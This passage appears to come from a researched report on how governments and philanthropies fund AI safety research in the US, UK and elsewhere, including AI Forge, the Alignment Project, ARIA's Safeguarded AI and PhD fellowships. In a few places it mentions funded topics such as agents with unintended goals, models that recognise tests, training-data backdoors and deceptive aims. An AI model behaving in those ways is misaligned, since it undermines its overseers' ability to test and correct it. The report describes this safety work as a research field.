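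These general programmes let researchers choose their topics, but a proposal still has to persuade their peers. An NSF programme officer usually consults three to ten outside experts before recommending an award. These reviewers are likely to favour questions that their own disciplines already recognise. This helps a robustness researcher with a record in computer security, but probably helps less with a new topic that has few established experts. Researchers whose ideas don't appeal to EA-aligned grantmakers can also apply to these programmes, where reviewers have no reason to share those grantmakers' priorities.

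The NSF also provides researchers with computing through the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and other tools supplied by 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that the resource has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. These figures cover all kinds of AI research, so they don't show how much of the computing goes to safety. Other federal money goes directly to students. MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* describes a new NSF scholarship in AI and cybersecurity that recipients repay by working for the government.

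### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

Defence and intelligence agencies were paying for work on robustness well before 2025. DARPA and IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, helped fund the 2020 paper on adaptive attacks. In July 2025, the White House called for a new DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness in its AI Action Plan. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* explains that the White House proposed the programme because unpredictable AI systems are hard to use for high-stakes national security tasks.

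In the plan, the government also promised to include these topics in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which sets federal research priorities. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed both commitments. He wanted the government to add subjects that companies neglect, such as interactions between AI systems.

DARPA and the NSF responded with AI Forge. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The resulting research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), sets 15 challenges, five for each of the plan's three areas. One challenge, on groups of AI agents in which an adversary has taken over some members, covers part of what O'Brien had asked for. DARPA intends to revise the list every six months.

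Much of the agenda overlaps with work on catastrophic risk. DARPA wants interpretability methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, because many current methods show only that a feature and a decision are correlated. The control challenges include designing secure "sandboxes", environments that limit what an AI agent can do, on the assumption that the agent may have learned goals its operators did not intend. DARPA also wants evaluations that still work when a model can recognise that it is being tested. The robustness challenges include hidden "backdoors", which an attacker can create by adding a few manipulated files to a model's training data.

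DARPA's purpose, however, is to make AI reliable enough for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt, and the NSF announcement presents faster adoption by industry and federal agencies as the hypothesis behind the programme. This purpose affects how DARPA frames some of the questions. Its challenge on continual learning, in which a deployed system keeps learning from new data, starts from the position that the operational benefits outweigh the risks. Researchers are to make such systems secure, and the challenge does not cover whether the armed forces should use them at all. Another challenge is about evaluating AI systems that carry out scientific research. Progress on it could speed up AI capabilities as well as make the results more trustworthy.

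Whether AI Forge counts as safety funding depends on the definition. A broad count would include most of its challenges. A narrow count by topic would still include many, and DARPA does mention human control over more capable future systems. A narrow count by stated purpose would exclude most or all of the programme.

AI Forge is much easier to classify by funder. The government funds it, and the agencies and companies that shaped its agenda don't come from effective altruism. The programme does recruit from some of the same communities. An organiser's post, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, advertised it on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read.

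The companies have a large role in the research, considering that they aren't paying for it directly. They helped to define the challenges, and DARPA plans to include them in the forum that will choose and manage projects. On its programme page, *AI Forge*, DARPA appeals to the companies by saying that university researchers will work on problems whose solutions the companies could use. Their involvement could make the results more practical, and it gives academics access to advanced models they could not otherwise afford to study. But a professor who wants to investigate something embarrassing to the industry might reasonably prefer a funder that doesn't invite the industry to help set its agenda.

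Progress has been slower than the announcements suggest. Nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's request for information in June. In late August, 13 months after the Action Plan, the forum's online platform, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. DARPA's page still described the forum in the future tense in late October.

The programme may also stay small. In its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected "several" awards a year and gave no overall budget. Even ten awards at the first cycle's limit of $1.5 million each would cost $15 million a year, excluding computing costs. That is more than the planned annual spending of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but about 1.5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026.

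### How a contract differs from a grant

A grant mainly obliges researchers to do the proposed work honestly and report on it. Under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, investigators sent the NSF annual reports, then a final report and a public summary, and the NSF passed information from the reports to Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Investigators did not have to deliver a working product by a set date. However, the government can end a grant early, and it terminated many research grants in 2025.

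An agency that buys research under contract can divide the work into milestones, such as a prototype after six months and a demonstration after twelve, and pay for later stages only if the earlier ones succeed. According to the vendor Granted AI, a typical DARPA programme has a small group of contractors working under one programme manager throughout. This arrangement suits problems where the agency knows in advance what a solution would look like. It is less suitable when researchers may discover that they were asking the wrong question, because changing direction can mean renegotiating the contract.

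AI Forge funds open-ended university research through subcontracts from a nonprofit called Riverside Research. Each university submits an outline of up to five pages on one of the programme's challenges. A Governing Council selects the best outlines, hears a presentation from each of those teams on a "Pitch Day" and chooses the winners. The winning teams have 12 months to do the work and then demonstrate their results to the council. The NSF's usual review by outside experts takes about six months, so the new process may be faster. It also lets representatives of the programme's intended users choose the projects, rather than academics who specialise in the topic.

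Twelve months is a short time for basic research. The budget can include students' stipends and tuition, but one award covers only a fraction of a PhD, so the student would need other funding afterwards. Teams that already have staff, code and data will find the deadline easiest to meet. A team starting a new line of research may spend several months on hiring alone.

The limit of one outline per university could matter even more. If a university sends several, Riverside evaluates only the first that meets the rules. Researchers can join teams led by other universities, but each university must choose which of its professors will lead a proposal. The University of Pennsylvania won two of the first 11 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards but could have led only one proposal in an AI Forge cycle. The rule spreads opportunities across more institutions but excludes good ideas from universities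 with many safety researchers. Independent nonprofits such as FAR.AI and Redwood Research can't lead proposals, although universities may bring in outside partners with approval.

Nationality rules further limit eligibility. In June, DARPA expected to require all key researchers to be American citizens or permanent residents. GovSignals' later guidance applies this restriction only to the principal investigator and co-investigators, so a foreign professor on a work visa can be a technical lead but cannot hold the award. Foreign students and postdoctoral researchers can also take part, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and identity documents and get approval before the pitch. American computer science departments have many foreign doctoral students, so these requirements are a real burden.

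AI Forge's publication rules are more liberal than those of many defence contracts. Its projects must qualify as fundamental research, the government's category for work that researchers normally publish openly. They are also expected to release their results under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone reuse the code. But universities must still accept the terms that a main contractor has to pass on to subcontractors. DARPA asked universities which of these terms usually delay an agreement and gave publication restrictions as an example, so universities will want to read the subcontract as well as the public guidance.

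One advantage over a standard grant is access to computing. Teams estimate the cloud computing and model access they need, and these costs don't count towards the $1.5 million. For an academic who studies large models, this could be worth more than extra salary. But the research then depends on access that may end with the project.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American counterpart of the UK AI Security Institute. Its documented role in AI Forge is advisory. It helped DARPA and the NSF choose the research challenges, and GovSignals lists it among 13 government sponsors, along with IARPA and several branches of the armed forces. The list does not show which sponsors contribute money. Neither DARPA nor the NSF describes a CAISI grant programme, and AI Forge applicants deal with Riverside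 Research rather than with CAISI. CAISI therefore seems to influence outside research by advising other agencies on what to fund, whereas the British institute also leads a grant fund.

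## Government programmes in the United Kingdom, Canada, Europe and Asia-Pacific

The British government funds external AI safety research through two bodies. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has run three grant schemes since 2024. Canada and Australia have both backed the largest, the Alignment Project. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs ambitious research that may well fail, has a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI and the systems it controls. The Alignment Project and ARIA have both funded teams abroad, whereas the American programmes reserve their awards for American institutions.

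### Sixty projects from 800 applications

The institute opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. At the launch, the UK government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to add grants, computing or investment in start-ups. The pool had reached £27 million by 20 February 2026, when the institute announced the first awards. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributes £5.6 million of the new money to OpenAI but gives no figure for Microsoft, which joined at the same time.

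Even the larger pool could fund only a small share of applications. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects in eight countries, which is about one in 13 of all applications and three in five of those shortlisted.

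After reading the applications, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, appealed on Bluesky for more donors. His team had about 100 very promising proposals and was £13–17 million short of what it needed to fund them. The new partners brought £12 million, just under the low end of that range, but only 60 projects received grants. If Irving measured the gap against the original £15 million, the 100 proposals would have cost £28–32 million, or about £300,000 each, while the 60 funded projects average £450,000. Budgets may have grown as applicants worked out their plans. Part of the pool may also consist of Amazon's cloud credits, worth £5 million according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Without those credits, the average would be about £370,000.

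The additional donors still made a large difference. At £450,000 a project, the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects, and OpenAI's money alone would have paid for another 12. The institute's staff already thought these proposals were good, so a shortage of money limited research in this round more than a shortage of ideas did.

### What the fund was looking for

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals. The first, which safety researchers usually call control, is to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when they try to. The second, usually called alignment, is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Both concern systems that act against their developers' intentions, so the fund counts as AI safety funding even under a narrow definition.

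The institute then divides the goals into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. An economist or a cryptographer can look up the questions in their own field without first learning the literature on AI risk. Some disciplines get much more detail than others. The institute says this reflects where its staff and collaborators have worked so far, and asks readers not to treat it as a sign of importance. Applicants may still favour the problems described in more detail, because it is easier to write a convincing proposal for them. The institute also refers applicants to research lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, so people answering a government call can pick up a company's or an EA-funded lab's view of the field.

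Three projects the institute chose to publicise give an idea of the range. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules and incentives affect what people do. Part of their project concerns memory. A developer can deliberately make an AI system forget things, which is not possible with a person, and this may offer new ways to influence its behaviour.

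At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing a method that follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to steer training away from solutions that are simple but misaligned.

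The third project is "Scientist AI", from the nonprofit LawZero. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims. The system also tracks the sources of its information to help it separate fact from opinion.

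These projects have little in common with most of the first awards in the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which went to work on robots, vehicles and power systems. Showcased projects are not a random sample, but the difference is consistent with the two calls for proposals. The NSF required a precise definition of safety, whereas the British institute described the problem of misaligned AI and asked researchers in many disciplines what they could offer.

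### How the institute chose the projects

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the application process. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. They also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. Reviewers judged whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", and whether the team was likely to deliver it.

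The deadline was 10 September 2025, and the institute planned to announce the shortlist a week later. To meet that schedule, it would have had to judge more than 160 applications every working day. Such a quick first round probably favours applicants with a recognisable record or an easily explained idea, although the institute may have taken longer than planned. The awards came about three months after the planned decision date.

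Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to develop the proposal with a "Research Sponsor" from the institute. The sponsors helped applicants improve their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would reduce risk. The institute therefore influenced the content of projects as well as the choice between them. This could help newcomers, who may have a useful technique but not know where it applies. It could also bring proposals closer to the institute's view of the problem. The institute gave the final assessment to an independent panel so that sponsors would not judge proposals they had helped to write.

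The "actionable" criterion called for tangible outputs and attention to the needs of industry or regulators. The funded projects include mathematics and learning theory, so the criterion evidently did not exclude abstract work, even though a theorem about training may have no users for years.

The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* opened the fund to any university, start-up, nonprofit or independent team in the world, subject to background checks. In practice an independent researcher needed an organisation, because the eligibility form accepted only three kinds of applicant:

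- academic institutions that could receive money from their own country's research funding agency, such as the NSF in the United States or the European Research Council in the European Union;
- nonprofits registered in their own country;
- companies, which had to accept extra terms from the coalition's funders.

Alignment Project grants normally ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, but could be larger. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the fund covers 100% of a project's eligible costs and pays the host organisation directly.

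The institute normally pays grants monthly, after the work is done, and payment depends on milestone reports. A university can easily cover salaries while it waits, but a new nonprofit with little in the bank may struggle. In exceptional cases, the institute can pay in advance. The milestone reports also make these grants somewhat like contracts, since a researcher whose plans change has to explain why the promised results are late or different.

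### Whether it counts as a government source

The sources of the £27 million are only partly known. OpenAI supplied 21%, so governments provided at most 79%. If the total includes Amazon's £5 million of credits, the two companies supplied 39% and governments at most 61%. The actual government share is probably lower, because other companies and private funds are also backers. The list of backers may overstate the number of donors. It includes Renaissance Philanthropy, which also helps to administer OpenAI's grant, so some of the money attributed to it may be OpenAI's.

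The government has a stronger claim on the choice test, because the institute wrote the agenda, screened the applications and assigned the sponsors. OpenAI's money arrived late in this process. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", and only increases the number of already vetted projects that can go ahead.

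The fund's rules allow more influence than that. Each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and funders other than the department may issue grant agreements with different terms. Some partners may therefore choose and pay for particular projects instead of contributing to a shared budget. OpenAI's statement is still believable for the first round, because the institute asked for money to fund proposals that its staff had already reviewed. It would be less reassuring for a later round in which OpenAI was a partner from the start.

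The companies also have less direct connections to the fund. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on its advisory board and, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, on OpenAI's board. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Neither connection shows that a company affected any award. Still, a researcher planning to criticise OpenAI's methods might wonder how the application would fare, and might choose a different topic without being asked to.

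OpenAI also argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and large amounts of computing, and that independent researchers should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. This is reasonable, since independent researchers usually lack the computing. It is also convenient for OpenAI, because theorists do not need access to its models and are less likely to find embarrassing faults in them. The institute's agenda already gave theory a large place when the fund opened, months before OpenAI joined, so the company's preference cannot explain that emphasis.

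The most obvious conflict of interest involves Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the advisory board and founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. Independent reviewers assessed the full proposals, and advising on research focus need not involve choosing projects. Because the field is small, a fund that excluded its advisers' organisations would lose either some of the best-known experts as advisers or some of the strongest applicants.

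The Alignment Project is linked to effective altruism through its staff as well as its donors. Alex Holness-Tofts, who led the project's strategy and operations, had earlier built a recruitment service for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and co-written the original introductory curriculum on effective altruism, according to his profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme. This makes the project a weaker example of independent judgement than an NSF programme, in which most reviewers have no such background. It is still reasonable to classify the fund as governmental by who chooses the grants, provided that a count by source of money assigns OpenAI's £5.6 million to a company.

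### The second round and the institute's new money

In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer, but it did not open as planned. By August the AI Security Institute had posted a notice on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute gave no reason in the notice.

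Irving and Holness-Tofts, two of the people most involved, have also left. 80,000 Hours introduces Irving as a co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new nonprofit working on the alignment of superintelligent AI, and Holness-Tofts is another co-founder. Their departures may have made a second round harder to run, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

Resolution has much more money than the government programme the former officials left. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution, the full amount is about £119 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's pool. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. The base grant includes a small budget for funding alignment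 research elsewhere, so some outside researchers who had hoped for a second government round may instead apply to the former officials, who are now spending EA-aligned money.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, promises the institute an additional £120 million for research, technical standards and model testing. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's pool, but the announcement does not mention grants to outside researchers. The institute could spend all of it on its own staff and computers, which would increase publicly funded safety research without giving university researchers new grants to apply for.

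The same package has two other sources of money that might reach outsiders. An additional £60 million will go to a procurement scheme that buys research on health and care and on AI security, assurance and safe adoption. The scheme buys solutions rather than supporting open-ended study. A separate £25 million challenge fund supports cyber defence and is for British innovators in AI and cybersecurity. Neither replaces a fund that would pay a foreign mathematician to study why models become misaligned.

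### The Challenge Fund and the systemic safety grants

The institute's other two schemes gave smaller grants for more applied work. The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and was worth £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits in Britain or abroad, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects. Its subjects included cyber-attacks, the misuse of AI, and ways to protect AI systems and the infrastructure that depends on them.

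As in the Alignment Project, the institute asked for a short expression of interest, and its staff then worked with shortlisted applicants. The institute planned to take about two to two and a half months from first application to decision, compared with six months for a typical NSF review. Companies could not apply.

Applicants also had to propose research that would not happen without the grant. This condition is meant to prevent crowding out, in which public money replaces money that another funder would have provided. It is hard to enforce because applicants who expect money from elsewhere have good reason not to mention it. The institute may also be more willing to believe that a small university group has no other source of funding than to believe the same of a well-known laboratory. In a procurement notice, the AI Security Institute (2025) gives 1 August 2025 as the closing date for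 a call it had published in July.

The Systemic AI Safety Grants, which the UK government announced at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, were the first grant scheme the AI Security Institute delivered. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 winning projects, each with a seed grant of up to £200,000, so the awards total at most £4 million. The projects concern the effects of AI spreading through financial markets, healthcare, transport and energy grids. Even an AI system that works as its developer intended can cause trouble if thousands of banks rely on it and it makes the same mistake for all of them.

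A narrow count of safety research would exclude many of these projects because they concern the resilience of society more than the behaviour of highly capable models, though a broad count could include the ones on reliability. The scheme has closed to applications, and its maximum cost is less than a sixth of the Alignment Project's pool, so including it hardly changes the total for British government funding.

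### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project and funds a single approach, with its teams working towards one shared set of tools. The programme aims to replace testing with proof, because testing can reveal failures but can never rule them out.

ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the method's four parts in the brief for its theory teams. Suppose an AI system will manage the flow of electricity through a power grid.

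1. Engineers, later with AI's help, write a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the grid behaves and how uncertain that behaviour is.
2. They write a *specification*, which states what counts as safe. It might require that the chance of overloading a line in a given year stays below one in a million.
3. A *controller*, which may be a neural network, decides what to do at each moment.
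4. A *proof certificate* gives a mathematical argument that this controller, acting in this world model, satisfies the specification.

A computer can check a certificate efficiently, even if finding the proof was very hard. People who rely on the system therefore have to trust only the checking program, the specification and the world model, not whoever produced the proof or the AI that helped.

The world model is the weak point, because a proof about a model of the grid doesn't cover a storm that the model leaves out. ARIA's teams try to limit this problem by "soundly over-approximating" the real system, which means using a model that allows everything the real system could do and some things it could not. A controller that is safe in every case the model allows is also safe in the real cases. But a very cautious model may allow so many unlikely disasters that no useful controller can be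 proved safe.

Safeguarded AI's approach therefore suits systems that engineers already understand well, such as power lines, much better than it suits chatbots. Nobody can model a chatbot's users as well as engineers can model a power line, and the NSF's workshop found that safety is harder to define for chatbots. Even if Safeguarded AI succeeded completely, other researchers would still have to solve much of the alignment problem.

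The theory teams are to produce a precise, dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will write the models, specifications and certificates. ARIA lists at least 11 active theory projects and seven closed ones, but does not say which of the closed projects finished and which it ended early. The active teams include groups led by Alessandro Abate and Sam Staton at the University of Oxford, Radu Calinescu at York and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham. Much of the work draws on category theory, a branch of mathematics useful for describing how parts combine into a whole. Other parts of the programme cover a software platform for these languages, their use by institutions and society, and applications.

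Two of the active theory projects are by independent researchers, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci. The Alignment Project would have required them to find a host organisation. ARIA also supported "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", a now-closed project by Vanessa Kosoy of the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience. Judging by its title, this project was closer to conventional alignment theory than most of the others.

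The programme appears to have changed direction. In its *Safeguarded AI TA2 Phase 1 proposal guidelines*, ARIA was looking for the best way to govern a single organisation that would carry out the second part of the research. That part is now headed "Applications". Under the theory teams' brief, the proofs would eventually verify AI systems, but the programme's current stated aim is for "fleets of AI agents" to verify critical software and infrastructure. In autumn 2026 the funding open to new applicants was for cybersecurity.

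Both versions could use the same mathematics, but they deal with different dangers. The first would restrain a powerful AI system that might otherwise cause harm. The second uses AI to protect society from attackers and accidents, and depends on certificates that people can check without trusting the agents. Software without exploitable faults would be valuable if AI makes attacks cheaper. A broad count of AI safety research would include both versions, while a narrow count would include the first, and the second only to the extent that it reduces catastrophic risks from AI.

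Public money can also be concentrated on one idea. The £27 million Alignment Project funds 60 projects in fields from economics to physics, while ARIA is spending more than twice as much on work that depends on formal verification becoming practical. ARIA's structure allows it to fund one approach on this scale, which few university departments could afford. But when its managers revise the plan, many teams may have to change direction together, whereas a failed Alignment Project grant affects one team.

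### Canada, Australia and continental Europe

The Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR backed the Alignment Project from its launch, and CIFAR advertised the call to researchers. Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's industry department, joined in February 2026. Joining an existing fund saves a smaller government the work of setting up its own. The British institute had already written an agenda, recruited advisers and sorted through 800 applications.

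The disadvantage is that the partner accepts an agenda that British officials wrote. The rule that lets each funder score applications by its own criteria reduces this disadvantage, and a partner that issues its own grant agreement could in principle support only projects that suit its national priorities. But it would still choose from proposals that had passed the British institute's first screening. A researcher who applies to a coalition of three governments therefore does not have three independent chances, because a rejection at that screening can rule out funding from all three.

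The coalition's announcements do not include amounts for the Canadian or Australian contributions, and a country's payment to a British fund is weak evidence of what it spends on safety research at home. Having a national safety institute is not good evidence of such spending either. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have such institutes, but an institute can test models and write guidelines without giving grants, as the American centre's advisory role in AI Forge illustrates.

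Researchers in continental Europe have received British money directly. ARIA's active theory projects include one led by Filippo Bonchi at the University of Pisa and another by Amar Hadzihasanovic at Tallinn University of Technology. European universities that qualify for grants from the European Research Council could also apply to the Alignment Project. The council supports research in every discipline, so any safety projects it funds are as hard to identify as those among the NSF's general grants.

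### Which programmes accept foreign applicants

The British grants were unusually open to foreign institutions, but the two most accessible calls have closed. ARIA has funded teams in Italy and Estonia, although each new call has its own conditions. The American programmes are included for comparison.

| Programme | Money | Who can lead a project | Foreign institutions | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
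| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £50,000 to £1 million each, from a £27 million pool | Universities, nonprofits and companies | Eligible worldwide | Closed; similar round unlikely in 2026 |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | £50,000 to £200,000 each, £5 million in total | Universities and nonprofits | Eligible | July 2025 call closed that August |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million in total | Past leaders include academics, nonprofit staff and independent researchers | Teams funded in Italy and Estonia | Rolling cybersecurity call open |
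| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | Up to $1.5 million each | American universities and research nonprofits | Could not lead | Closed since January 2024 |
| AI Forge (US) | Up to $1.5 million each in the first cycle | American universities and military academies | Cannot lead | Selecting its first projects |

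## How a PhD in AI safety is paid for

A PhD takes about five years in the United States and about four in Britain, longer than most AI safety grants last. Doctoral students therefore depend mainly on money not specific to safety, such as teaching posts, general fellowships, national training schemes and grants their supervisors won for other research. Estimates of AI safety funding include little of this money, although some of the students who receive it work on safety. How freely they can do so depends on who sets the topic and whether a funder has to approve a change of topic.

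### American students combine several sources

An American computer science department usually promises its PhD students several years of funding if they make satisfactory progress. It rarely pays for all those years from one source. A typical student goes through some of these stages:

1. *Department support.* In the first year, many students live on university money while they take courses and look for a supervisor.
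2. *Teaching.* A teaching assistant runs classes and marks work, often for up to 20 hours a week, in return for tuition and a stipend.
3. *Research assistantship.* Once a student has joined a research group, the supervisor's grant pays the tuition and stipend.
4. *Portable fellowship.* A few students win an award from an outside funder, which replaces the other sources for some years and can usually move with them to another university.

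During the first two stages, the student and supervisor choose the topic. The student can move to safety research as soon as a supervisor agrees, without asking a funder, though teaching leaves less time for research.

An assistantship gives less freedom, because the professor set out the topic in the grant proposal. For a student on a robotics grant to study deception in language models, the professor would have to interpret the grant broadly, ask the funder for permission, or find the student other money. Some students do safety research as a side project instead, which is easier for theoretical work than for experiments that need a lot of computing.

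Assistantships also depend on how many grants professors win. Zhang (2026), in *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*, reports that the number of NSF awards in 2026 was about 40% below average. The agency also terminated more than 1,600 research grants in 2025, nearly half of them on science education. A student paid from a grant that ends early needs new funding quickly. A student with a portable fellowship is much less exposed to these cuts, and can also join a professor who is interested in safety but has no grant for it.

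### The National Science Foundation's fellowship

The NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship is the largest of the general American schemes described here. It offers a stipend of $37,000 a year for three years, which fellows can spread over five years (NSF, 2026). It also pays the university $16,000 a year in place of tuition and fees. The university has to cover any tuition above that amount and gets nothing for indirect costs. Fellows owe no service, and they can transfer to another American university after the first year.

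Applicants for the NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship write a two-page research plan, but reviewers also judge their general promise as researchers. Fellows need the NSF's approval for major changes in scope. A fellow who planned to study computer vision could probably switch to adversarial robustness without asking, but a chemist would probably need approval to switch to AI alignment.

The list of eligible subjects suits technical safety research. Artificial intelligence is listed as a subfield of all ten major fields, and computer science applicants can also choose machine learning, formal methods or cybersecurity. Two former programme officers told Zhang that the 2025 awards heavily favoured AI, machine learning and quantum information science. If that preference continues, safety researchers can benefit from it without mentioning catastrophic risk.

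Students of AI governance have fewer options. For the 2027 awards, the NSF removed its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences from the programme. Economics, sociology, and science and technology studies are still eligible, but political science isn't on the list. In a joint statement with other organisations, the American Political Science Association objected to the removal of several major social sciences (APSA, 2026). The NSF also excludes research expressly meant to bring about a particular policy, though it accepts research that could inform policy. A thesis in economics on how liability affects AI developers might qualify, while one designed to promote a specific liability law would not.

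The number of fellowships has changed sharply from year to year. The NSF planned 2,300 for 2025, selected 1,000, and added 500 two months later. For 2026, it announced 2,500 fellows, chosen from nearly 14,000 applicants, a success rate of about 18%. It expects to award 1,500 fellowships in 2027, which would lower the success rate to about 11% if the number of applicants stayed the same. Congress could still fund more.

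Applicants also had little time to prepare. The NSF published the 2027 rules on 25 August 2026, eight weeks before the computer science deadline of 20 October. In the previous round, the agency rejected at least dozens of applications as ineligible without reviewing them, even though their topics seemed to fit the rules, according to Eos' *Graduate Students’ NSF Fellowship Applications Are Being “Returned Without Review”*. Most of the topics applicants reported were in the life sciences, so probably few safety students were affected.

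The exclusion of second-year graduate students, which began with the 2026 competition, probably matters more for safety research. Once they start a PhD, students can apply only once, in their first year, when many haven't yet found a supervisor. A student who becomes interested in AI safety in the second year can keep an existing fellowship but can't apply for a new one.

### The defence and Hertz fellowships

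The National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate (NDSEG) Fellowship pays more than the NSF's. It covers full tuition and required fees and provides $43,200 a year to live on. Its disciplines include AI and machine learning, but each student's research has to match a topic in the armed forces' research announcements. Research on robustness or cybersecurity could easily fit. A student who later wanted to move to an unrelated safety question would have to check with the programme first.

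The NDSEG fellowship is open to US citizens and nationals, but not to permanent residents. Under its 2025 rules, students in their first two years of graduate study could apply, including some who are now too far along for the NSF fellowship. NDSEG is much smaller than the NSF programme. It selected 102 fellows for three-year awards in 2026 (NDSEG, 2026), although it advertises 150–350 a year. Applications for 2027 closed on 30 October 2026.

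The private Hertz Foundation gives students the most freedom. According to its *Hertz Fellowship Frequently Asked Questions*, the fellowship funds "individual students, not a specific project", and applicants don't have to propose any research. A fellow could therefore take up AI safety at any point if a supervisor agreed. The fellowship lasts up to five years, is worth up to $250,000, and can be combined with an NSF or defence award.

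Hertz fellows must be American citizens or permanent residents and study in the United States, in the physical or biological sciences, mathematics or engineering. In ten years, the foundation has accepted only two students who were past their first year of graduate study. The Hertz Foundation's *2027 Hertz Fellowship Application Now Open* (2026) gives 30 October as the deadline and describes a network of more than 1,300 people after almost 70 years of awards, which suggests roughly 20 new fellows a year across all subjects. One of the two people who lead selection works on science and global health at Coefficient Giving. Her role is weak evidence of EA influence on research topics, because applicants don't propose a project.

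### British studentships and the limits on foreign students

In Britain, students usually apply for a funded place. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, gives a training grant to a university, which awards studentships. Under UKRI (2023) rules for doctoral training centres, each studentship should last four years and include a stipend, the tuition fee and some money for research and training.

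Many of these places are in Centres for Doctoral Training, which admit a group of students each year and teach them together. According to the University of York, UKRI awarded £117 million to 12 such centres for AI, an average of just under £10 million each. In its call for applications, UKRI expected a centre to have about 20 to 40 supervisors and to train at least 50 students in total.

The University of York hosts the centre most relevant to safety. Its *UKRI AI SAINTS CDT* calls the centre "the UK’s first PhD programme wholly dedicated to the safety of AI". The centre studies how to show that autonomous systems, such as robots, remain safe throughout their working lives. The university's *Sociology to play lead role in multidisciplinary centre for doctoral training* says it will recruit 12 researchers a year for five years, in computer science, philosophy, sociology, law and economics.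 A broad count of AI safety funding would include the whole centre, while a count limited to catastrophic risk would include probably only a minority of its projects, given its focus.

A centre sets the overall theme, and students choose or develop a project with a supervisor. Other British studentships come with a project that the supervisor has already defined. At York, every project is about safety. The UKRI AI CDT in Decision Making for Complex Systems, run by Manchester and Cambridge, covers uncertainty and systems in which humans take part in decisions, so a student there could also find a safety topic. Centres focused on food production or the environment, which are also on UKRI's list, have less room for safety projects. In general, students can move to safety without asking the funder if the new project fits the centre's theme and they have a suitable supervisor.

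UKRI's minimum PhD stipend rose to £21,805 in October 2026, or £23,805 in London, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students* (2026). UKRI also pays the university a minimum fee of £5,238. Under a government pilot called TechExpert, 500 new students at selected centres, including Oxford's centre for autonomous intelligent machines, get stipends of £31,000, according to the University of Oxford's *Government's national skills drive increases tech-focused doctoral stipends*. Northumbria University's *Apply for a PhD* says the higher stipend is only for students who started in 2026–27, who have to spend up to ten days a year on activities such as outreach.

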